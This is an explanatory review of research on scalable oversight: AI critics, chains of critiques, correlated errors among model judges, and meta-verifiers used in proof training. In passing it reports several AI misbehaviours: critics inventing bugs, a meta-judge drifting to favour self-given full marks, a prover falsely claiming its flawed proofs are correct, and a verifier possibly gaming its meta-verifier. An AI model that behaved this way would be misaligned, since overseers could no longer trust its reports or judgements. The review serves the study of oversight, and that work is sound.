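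A longer list could just mean that the labelers believed whatever the model suggested. To check this, the researchers used summaries that people had deliberately written with a subtle flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the critiques valid when labelers worked alone and 71% when they had help. Labelers with help took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15% of those, so they seem to have screened its suggestions about as well as their own ideas. They still accepted a fair number of bad suggestions and missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

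These labelers weren't weaker than the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were no more capable than people at summarising and that a person can evaluate a summary in about ten minutes. People wrote more helpful critiques than the model did. The experiment shows that a less capable critic can help a competent judge, which is easier than helping a judge who doesn't understand the work.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code, which is harder to review. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To get bugs with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones and describe each as if they had caught it in a code review. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially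 more of the inserted bugs.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly identified that someone could get round this check by giving another folder a similar name. It also listed opening files only for reading as a problem that might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues note that some of the model's objections were overstated. A reader with little knowledge of security might find both objections equally convincing.

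CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Critiques that raised more points tended to contain both more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers then let contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and they contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. We would expect this if a second reader is better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the first critic missed.

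The contractors couldn't always tell good critiques from bad ones. When they saw a description of the inserted bug, they agreed fairly well about whether a critique had mentioned it. But when McAleese and colleagues drew code from ordinary ChatGPT use and gave no such description, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. A supervisor of difficult work usually won't know beforehand what is wrong with it either.

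This disagreement may also have affected training. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a less accurate reward model, which produced a weaker critic. If so, unreliable judgments of critiques could limit how good the critics become.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When contractors used its critiques to re-evaluate answers in which it had reported a problem, they substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

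The researchers had less success on difficult competition problems. They gave contractors a correct program, an incorrect one, and a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program and couldn't run either one. The critiques didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution while the critic wrote only one critique of each program. This test used an early critic, and a more capable one might do better. Still, this test comes closest to what oversight requires because it measured whether people reached the right verdict, not how many bugs they listed. The researchers also didn't know whether critique would work as a building block for recursive reward modeling, or when a second step would become worthwhile.

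### A weak critic that doesn't give a verdict

If a weak judge can't reliably decide whether an answer is right, one alternative is to give it an easier task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a weak model suggest how a stronger model could revise its answer. Its feedback might be that the reasoning omits a condition or that the answer should cover a boundary case. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or judge whether the answer is correct.

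In their first experiment, neither model received training on the critiques. The strong model answered, the weak model commented, and the strong model answered again with the comment available. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

| Test | Strong model and critic | One attempt, alone and with critique (%) | Sixteen attempts, alone and with critiques (%) |
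|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 (14B) and Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.51, 51.99 | 83.84, 90.40 |
| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B) and Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.61, 72.11 | 77.82, 90.76 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B | 71.67, 75.00 | 86.67, 90.00 |

On AIME, the critic solved only 40% of the problems when it worked alone, yet it appeared to help a model that solved 72%, although the improvement was two problems out of 60. The scores for sixteen attempts count a problem as solved if any of the sixteen final answers is right, but a supervisor without an answer key wouldn't know which one to use.

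Some of the gain in the table may also come from revising rather than from the critique itself. With a critique, the strong model looks at its first answer and tries again, whereas the comparison model only writes new answers from scratch. Jin and colleagues also tested critiques selected to be bad. Where they could, they picked one that had led the strong model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Even with these critiques, the model scored 68.29% on IFEval in one attempt, compared with 61.61% on its own, so much of the gain on IFEval probably comes from the chance to revise. On GPQA Diamond, the bad critiques brought the sixteen-attempt score slightly below that of the unaided model, so the quality of the critique seems to matter more there.

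The second experiment trained the strong model to keep the benefit when no critic was present. The model wrote eight answers to each question, received a critique of each and revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful. They then trained the model so that its next-word predictions without the critique moved closer to those it made with the critique. They repeated the process with new answers from the updated model.

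Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. On a held-out set of 121 GPQA questions, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model critiqued a 4-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.26% after ten. The gain therefore depends on stopping training at the right time, and finding that time requires labelled questions.

The filter has the same requirement, because it depends on knowing which revised answers are correct. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with situations where reliable labels are unavailable, but their training still uses such labels. Their results cover only first-order critique, and the stronger model decides what to do with each suggestion. This can work well when the model is trying to improve its answer, but it gives a supervisor no independent way to know whether the revised answer is right.

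### Which models could act as judges

To test weak judges properly, researchers need work with known errors that the judges can't easily find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of such work, covering medicine, science and mathematics, programming, and other specialist subjects. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, and experts have recorded what is wrong with most of the flawed ones.

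The medical collection shows how badly an unaided human judge can do. The researchers mostly chose exam questions that a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, then asked clinicians to evaluate its explanations. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. In the human baseline, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but 56% of the flawed ones. Some of these errors may reflect differences between British and American medicine, since most of the clinicians practised in Britain and the exam was American, but approving flawed answers this often still makes oversight difficult.

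For the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared eight models released in 2024 and 2025. They propose using a weak model as the judge, a stronger one as the system under supervision, and expert labels to show which was right. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model on several of the tasks and would suit the judge's role. GPT-4o could often tell that a science solution was flawed but was worse than its rivals at identifying the error, so it might suit a different experiment that tests whether a critic that locates errors helps it. Recchia and colleagues measured each model separately, so their results don't show that any of these models can supervise another.

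The programming collection contains a direct test of second-order critique. For each program, GPT-4 wrote one argument that it was correct and another that it was faulty, sometimes after being told to imagine a manipulative programmer. Two human programmers first judged each program, then looked for problems in both arguments. Models did two similar tasks, judging either the program or an argument about it.

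Scores were lower on the arguments than on the programs, the opposite of what we would expect if critiques were easier to judge than the original work. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge accepts more of the correct items and fewer of the flawed ones. The expert baseline scored 0.984 on programs and 0.890 on arguments, and the best model scores were 0.981 and 0.970. The arguments included a larger share of flawed items, which can lower F1, but the experts' plain accuracy also fell, from 98.4% to 92.2%. The tasks weren't perfectly matched, because the programmers gave a verdict on each program but were asked to list problems in each argument. The programs were also easy enough for experts to judge almost perfectly, which left little room for an argument to help. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a critique is always easier to judge than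 the work it concerns.

The programmers also found problems with the reasoning in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict on whether the program worked. Recchia and colleagues tested whether judges could identify the faults in such arguments. Human experts matched the recorded explanation 26% of the time, and the best model matched it 40% of the time. For arguments that reached the wrong verdict, the figures were 60% and 77%. Part of the difficulty may be that an argument can have several faults and the researchers compared each judge's explanation with only one expert's.

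Wen and colleagues would not have detected this problem, because they scored each critique by its final answer. A critic who confirmed a correct answer because of a bad argument would have received full marks, even though the same critic might approve an equally bad argument for a wrong answer on the next question.

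## Language models as critics of critiques: when another level corrects errors and when it repeats them

People can judge a few hundred critique chains, but not every output that training generates. To use recursive critique on that scale, developers would have to let models write every level and give the final verdict. Wen and colleagues tested this arrangement as well, and it worked much less well than having people write the critiques.

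### A model reviewing its own work

Wen and colleagues used five sets of questions: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), broad knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question (MMLU-Pro), and yes-or-no reading comprehension (BoolQ). For each question, a model wrote seven responses, then five critiques of the first two responses, three second-order critiques and one third-order critique. Each critic read two texts from the level below. The researchers repeated this process ten times per question and averaged the results.

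The researchers chose these numbers to equalize effort, counting each text as one unit. A third-order critique needs two texts from each of the three levels below it, so it takes seven texts, including itself. Five first-order critiques and the two responses they discuss also make seven. The researchers could then compare a third-order critique with effort-matched votes, which are majority votes among lower-level judgments that take about as much effort in total. Counting every text equally somewhat understates the effort at higher levels, where the model has more to read.

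Across a wide range of models, critiques of every order were generally no more accurate than the original responses. Wen and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited ability to criticise themselves and may need training for it.

They then looked at harder questions, keeping only those a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. They report these results for Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

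| Questions | Model | Response | First-order critique | Second-order | Third-order | Vote of five first-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma2 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 25.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 31.7 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| GPQA | Gemma2 | 19.7 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma2 | 24.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
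| | Qwen2.5 | 25.7 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 38.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma2 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| BoolQ | Gemma2 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 30.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26.0 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 24.5 |

The first critique improved accuracy in all ten rows, by one to fifteen points, but further levels of critique added little. Second-order critiques were less accurate than first-order ones in seven rows, and third-order critiques beat first-order ones in only five. Qwen2.5 did better than Gemma2 at the higher levels. Its third-order critiques beat the effort-matched vote of first-order critiques on all five sets of questions, though usually by about a point, while Gemma2's did so on two.

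### Whether the choice of questions inflates the gains

The gains depend partly on which questions the researchers kept. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would get 25% right, and both models scored below that at every stage. Guessing would get half of the BoolQ questions right, but the models scored between 26% and 33%. When a model usually picks the wrong answer to a question, a critic can raise accuracy just by being less consistent, even if it doesn't understand the question any better.

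Luck in selecting the questions may also affect the results. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If the researchers measure its accuracy from ten attempts, there is a 35% chance that it gets six or fewer right and the question enters the harder set. In those cases it gets 5.4 right on average. A fresh attempt would still have a 70% chance of being right, so accuracy would seem to rise from 54% to 70% even if the second attempt ignored the first. The lower cutoff has the opposite effect. A question with a 10% chance of success enters the set only if the model gets it right at least once. Its measured accuracy is then about 15% on average, so accuracy would seem to fall from about 15% to 10% on a fresh attempt. The net effect depends on how many questions lie near each cutoff, and it would be smaller if the researchers averaged over all seventy responses per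 question.

Selecting harder questions also makes majority voting less accurate. If a model's most common answer is wrong, taking the majority of seven responses makes a wrong verdict more likely than asking once. In eight of the ten rows, the vote was less accurate than a single response. Effort-matched votes are therefore a weaker baseline on the harder questions than they would be on the full datasets, where the most common answer is more often right.

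The critics seem to have done more than count answers. Wen and colleagues also computed a naive vote, which takes the majority among all the answers in the texts that a critic reads, and third-order critiques beat it in every row, by between half a point and five points. But the full datasets better show what a supervisor could expect, because a supervisor doesn't know beforehand which questions the model tends to get wrong.

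### What happens when two critics agree

The researchers also grouped the results by whether the two texts from the level below had the right answer, and calculated how often the next critic was right in each group. This breakdown explains much of the pattern.

| Critic | Model | One right, one wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Gemma2 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 13.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 55.5 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
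| Second-order | Gemma2 | 46.5 | 89.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 55.7 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Third-order | Gemma2 | 51.1 | 92.8 | 2.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 52.3 | 98.9 | 1.3 |

When one input was right and the other wrong, the critics chose correctly between 42% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for copying one of the two at random. When both were wrong, the critics almost never corrected the error, except for Gemma2's first critic, which did so in about one case in seven. Qwen2.5 nearly always agreed with two right inputs, and it failed to correct two wrong ones almost as often.

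Gemma2's first critic behaved differently. It abandoned the right answer in more than a third of the cases where both responses had it. Its figures help explain how critiques can improve accuracy on hard questions but not in general. If two independent responses are each right 20% of the time, both are right in 4% of cases, exactly one in 32%, and neither in 64%. Based on the critic's figures, accuracy would then be about 25%, a gain of five points. If each response is right 60% of the time, accuracy would be only 46%, a loss of 14 points. The critic neither helps nor hurts when each response is right about 30% of the time. Gemma2's responses averaged between 20% and 31% on the harder questions, so the researchers had picked the range in which such a critic does least harm.

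### A simple model of how errors pass up the chain

The following model is a simplification for illustration and doesn't come from Wen and colleagues. It treats each critic's answer as simply right or wrong. Suppose that two critics at one level are each right with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both are right is

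p² + ρp(1 − p),

and the chance that exactly one is right is

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Now suppose that the next critic always follows the other two when both are right or both are wrong. When only one is right, it picks that one with probability a. Its accuracy is therefore

p² + ρp(1 − p) + 2a·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

To find the gain, subtract p. Because p − p² equals p(1 − p), the first two terms are smaller than p by p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The last term adds 2a times that same amount. The gain is

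p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)(2a − 1).

So another level helps only if the critics below sometimes disagree (ρ is below 1) and the next critic settles their disagreements correctly more than half the time (a is above one half). The extra critic makes no difference if a is one half, and makes the results worse if a is lower, as for Gemma2's first two levels.

With p = 0.6, a = 0.7 and independent errors, both critics are right on 36 of 100 questions, exactly one is right on 48, and both are wrong on 16. The next critic is right on the 36 and on 33.6 of the 48, for a total of 69.6. If ρ is 0.6, both critics are right on 50.4 questions and they disagree on only 19.2. The next critic is right on 13.4 of those 19.2, which brings the total to 63.8. Repeating the calculation gives the first two rows of the next table.

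| Assumption | Start | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 at every level | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.849 |
| ρ = 0.6 at every level | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| Independent responses, but critics read the same texts | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

The case in the first row is hard to achieve in practice, because critics' errors can stay independent only if each critic reads separate texts. A third-order critique would then need eight responses, four first-order critiques, and two second-order critiques below it. Counting the third-order critique itself, that makes fifteen texts instead of seven.

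In Wen and colleagues' protocol, both first-order critics read the same two responses, so if both responses are wrong, both critics will be wrong too. The third row applies the model to this arrangement, assuming that critics still settle each disagreement independently. Although the responses are uncorrelated, the correlation is 0.52 between the first-order critics and 0.78 between the second-order ones, so each level improves accuracy less than the one before. Accuracy in this example can't rise above 76.6% however many levels are added, mainly because both responses are wrong on 16% of the questions and no later critic goes back to solve them.

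A supervisor could spend the same effort on seven independent responses and take a majority vote. With p = 0.6 and only two possible answers, the vote is right 71% of the time. The third row beats the vote at three levels, but only because a is 0.7. To match the vote, the critics must settle about 64% of disagreements correctly. With Qwen2.5's first-order figure of 55.5%, the chain would reach only 64.6%.

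Critique has an advantage over voting when p is below one half. With p = 0.4, a majority vote among seven responses is right only 29% of the time. A critique chain with a = 0.7 would still improve accuracy, to 55%, because each critic reads the reasons and can side with a right answer even when most responses are wrong. This is probably the best argument for critique over voting, but it holds only if critics can tell a good reason from a bad one.

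The model fits Qwen2.5 fairly well because Qwen2.5 almost always followed two inputs that were both right or both wrong. It fits Gemma2's first critic badly because that critic often rejected right answers. It also can't explain why Qwen2.5 and Gemma2 both gained about 14 or 15 points from the first critique on TruthfulQA. Starting from Qwen2.5's 25.7%, the critic would have to settle at least 86% of disagreements correctly to produce such a gain, even with independent responses. Either the critic did much better on those questions than it did overall, or some of the gain came from new answers or from the selection.

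### Why people did better with the same protocol

Wen and colleagues report that accuracy rose at every level when 32 graduates critiqued one another's work under the same rules. On 64 high-school mathematics questions, accuracy was 66% for responses, 83% for critiques, 91% for second-order critiques and 94% for third-order critiques. A vote among seven responses reached 86%, and a vote among five critiques reached 88%. On an English reading test, accuracy rose from 49% for responses to 58%, 61% and 67% for the three successive levels of critique, while a vote among five critiques reached 63%.

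Under the model, the first step in mathematics required people to settle at least 86% of disagreements correctly, or to find right answers that neither response had given. If their errors were correlated, the figure must have been higher. Different people wrote the texts, which gave them an advantage over a language model reviewing itself. Someone who had forgotten a rule of algebra could pass the question to someone who remembered it, whereas a second sample from the same language model is more likely to lack the same knowledge.

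The two experiments used different questions, so they don't show that people are better critics in general. The last rise in mathematics, from 91% to 94%, is a difference of only two questions out of 64. But the comparison suggests that something other than the protocol held the models back.

### Shared mistakes between different models

A developer could try to lower ρ by using a different model for each critic. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured in several ways.

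The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers adjusted for company and design. In a chain of critiques, two wrong inputs will therefore often support the same wrong answer, and the next critic won't see a disagreement that might prompt a closer look.

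Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The second problem matters for scalable oversight because the judge is usually less capable than the model it judges.

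Counting agreements can be misleading, because two very accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on at least 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much more each pair of models agreed than independent models with the same accuracies would. On their scale, 0 means no excess agreement and 1 is the maximum. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for the probability each model gave each option.

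They then asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because more accurate models also resemble a good judge more closely. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

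Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of varying ability. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and harder questions explained only a little of this. If the trend continues, mixing models will help less as the work becomes harder for people to check. They note that their evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the bias, someone would have to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

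Evidence from 2026 covers newer models and gives a better idea of realistic values for ρ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judged which of two answers was better, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. In the example with p = 0.6 and a = 0.7, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the first extra level's gain from 9.6 points to 7.7, and a correlation of 0.38 would reduce it to 6. Two critiques from exactly the same model are probably more correlated than that.

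By a standard formula, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) credits to Kohli (2026), k judges with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that number to five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower estimate for another panel, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4. The best single judge in that study beat the panel, and established methods of combining the votes couldn't close the gap that correlation had created.

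However, the average correlation may not be the most useful figure for deciding whether to add a critic. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* argues that extra checking can be valuable on a small, identifiable group of questions where one more vote could change the result, and that this doesn't show up in an average. The same reasoning applies to critique chains, since another critic can improve accuracy only where the earlier texts in the chain disagree or where it looks for an error they all missed. A developer could save effort by stopping when critics agree, but would then accept every mistake they share.

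A test of Colombian law shows how often that could happen. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so a critic who could always recognise the best argument would have had a lot to gain, though less than this figure implies, because a lucky guess has no good argument behind it for a critic to recognise. If the questions had four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer almost 99% of the time.

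It may be possible to choose critics whose mistakes overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models using ordinary file compression. Two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers measured this similarity in responses to open-ended prompts, after removing the part due only to how often each model used particular characters. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

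The pairs least alike in this sense had about half as much excess overlap in their mistakes as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, where 0 is chance). Differences in meaning had almost no effect on this overlap, so two critics that express different opinions in open-ended conversation may still fail on the same problems. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

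### How well models judge a critique

The other important quantity in the model is *a*, the chance that a critic sides with the right answer when the inputs disagree. Final answers are a rough way to study this, because a critic may reach the right answer for a bad reason. Two research groups have directly measured how well models assess critiques.

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on nine kinds of task, from translation to code. In the feedback test, a model scored the quality of a response. In the meta-feedback test, which tests second-order critique, it scored the quality of another model's critique of a response. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the model's scores and human scores, and multiplied it by 100 so that perfect agreement is 100.

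Models averaged 35.8 on feedback and 23.0 on meta-feedback. This counts against the first hypothesis, especially because the meta-feedback test let them see a reference critique that GPT-4 had drafted and human experts had corrected. All the critiques came from four models that the researchers had chosen for their skill. If those critiques varied less in quality than the responses did, they would be harder to rank, which may explain part of the difference.

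The strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, showed no such gap, scoring 63.5 on feedback and 62.9 on meta-feedback. On a smaller development set, however, its meta-feedback score fell from 66.2 to 47.3 when the researchers removed the reference critiques. Supervisors have no reference critiques for work that nobody can check, so the test without them is closer to the conditions of scalable oversight. People averaged 79.0 on the development set.

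The type of task made a large difference. Three of the four averages below are lower than the overall averages, probably because pooling tasks of different difficulty raises the correlation.

| Tasks | Feedback | Meta-feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 18.5 | 23.1 |

In mathematics and code, models judged critiques better than they judged responses. In the five language tasks, their scores for critiques were almost unrelated to human scores. We would expect this if second-order critique works by checking stated flaws. The next critic can test a claim that a line of code fails on an empty list, but to assess a claim that a summary has the wrong emphasis, it has to make much the same judgement as the first critic. The reference critiques may also have helped more in mathematics and code, where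 a reference can give the correct result.

Lan and colleagues also found that models' critiques most often failed by missing errors or leaving out useful suggestions. High-quality responses were the hardest to criticise, since nearly half of their errors were subtle. A second-order critic that can check only the critique's claims wouldn't notice most of these omissions.

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) measured a critique's false statements and omissions separately. Their method, MetaCritique, breaks a critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision is the share of these statements that are true. Recall is the share of the statements in a reference critique that the critique also covers.

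Suppose a critic writes that step 7 of the ten-step proof divides by x − y, that x may equal y, and that the theorem is therefore false. The first two statements are true. The third doesn't follow, because a bad proof can have a true conclusion. If the theorem is true, precision is two thirds. If a complete critique would contain four points and this one covers one, recall is one quarter. The F1 score, which combines the two, is then 0.36.

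A second-order critic can estimate a critique's precision by checking the statements it contains. Measuring recall requires a reference for what the critique should have contained, which someone has to write first. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the references and judge the individual statements. Its judgments matched human labels 88% to 89% of the time for precision and 85% to 87% for recall, while people doing the same task on a sample scored between 85% and 90%. Without a reference answer prepared beforehand, GPT-4's accuracy on precision fell to 86% for critiques written by people and 81% for those written by models.

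Breaking critiques into statements seems to help in evaluating them. For critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 scores correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 gave each critique a mark out of seven. The comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human labellers worked with the same GPT-4 references and the same list of statements. If a reference critique missed a flaw, neither set of scores would reflect it.

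By these measures, critiques written by people had 83% precision and 61% recall, compared with 76% and 71% for those from Auto-J, the best open model for writing critiques. The human critiques were less than half as long as the average model's, which helps explain their lower recall. Both sets of critiques were more accurate than complete, so the larger problem was omissions, which a second critic can't easily see.

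### What a model knows but doesn't write down

A model may also detect flaws that its critiques never mention. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model produces answers, tells good answers from flawed ones, and writes critiques that someone else can check. They called the differences the generator-discriminator-critique gap. If a model is better at telling answers apart than at criticising them, it has some information about flaws that it can't or doesn't state. They found such a gap on 3-SAT and in picking out honest summaries, where the model's own scores worked better than its critiques.

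The gap between detecting an error and locating it could be more harmful in a longer chain, because each critic passes on only what it writes. If the first critic assigns a 40% chance that a response contains an error but can't locate it, it may report no flaw, and the second critic then receives no warning. Passing the probability along with the critique would at least preserve that warning.

### Training a model to judge its own judgements

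If models are poor at settling disagreements between critics, developers can try to train the skill. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had one model, Llama 3 8B, answer questions, score its own answers, and then act as a meta-judge, choosing the better judgement from pairs of its own. They used the scores to train it to answer and the meta-judge's choices to train it to score. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares answers to general requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

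That result shows that an outside judge rated the answers as better, but it doesn't show that the model's judgements became more accurate. After the first round of training, the meta-judge also developed a bias and nearly always preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score, which pushed the model towards giving its answers full marks. The same model did all three jobs, so nothing outside it could correct a preference shared across them. Developers can avoid some of this by training a separate meta-verifier on human labels of whether the reported errors exist.

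## Systems that separate finding errors from checking them

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier of this kind. They wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so they needed a way to score its proofs. Marking the final answer wasn't enough, because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to mark. They trained a second model, the verifier, to read a proof, describe its errors and give it a score.

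### Rewarding a verifier for real errors

The verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier's reward depended on whether its analysis followed the required format and on how close its score s′ came to the mathematician's score s, measured as 1 − |s′ − s|.

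That reward doesn't depend on which errors the verifier describes. Suppose an expert gives the ten-step proof 0 because step 7 divides by x − y. A verifier that also gives it 0, but reports a nonexistent sign error in step 3, earns the full reward. Training therefore wouldn't discourage invented errors as long as the proof had a real flaw that justified the score.

To close this gap, the researchers asked mathematicians to rate the verifier's analyses and trained the meta-verifier to do the same. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

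R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the three parts are multiplied together, a verifier can't make up for an invented error by giving the right score. The next table applies the rating rules to the ten-step proof, assuming each analysis has the right format and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier reports | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The division in step 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
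| The division in step 7 and an invented error in step 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the invented error in step 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The division in step 7, as a minor error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the meta-verifier is instructed to accept a report of no errors as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious ones. This limits its task to checking stated flaws, but only the expert's score then penalises a verifier for missing errors.

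After training with the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier rated that quality, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly, without the analyses being better. Mathematicians had already rated analyses for the training data and could have rated samples from before and after, but Shao and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The unchanged accuracy suggests that meta-verification made the explanations more reliable without helping the verifier recognise more bad proofs.

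The researchers used the same idea to make the proof-writing model more honest about its own work. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward weighted 76% on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a proof that scores 0 therefore gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws, and 0 if it claims the proof is correct.

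### Labelling proofs without people

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, and mathematicians needed more time to label new proofs for training the verifier. Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure that has three settings, n, m and k.

The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the n analyses contains a confirmed error, the proof gets a score of 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is left out of the training data.

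For example, let n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and suppose five analyses of a proof find no errors, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. Each of the two lowest analyses gets five checks. If at least three checks support each one, the proof gets 0. If the checks support only one of them, the procedure can't label the proof, because a 0 requires two confirmed objections and a 1 requires none.

The procedure reduces the problem of no-flaw verdicts by searching for flaws many times. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, sixteen independent analyses will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But all the analyses come from the same model, and correlated errors make repeated searches less useful. If the verifier never recognises a flaw, the proof will pass however many analyses are run, and it will enter the training data as an example of a good proof. The same happens if the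 verifier finds a real flaw but the meta-verifier keeps dismissing it.

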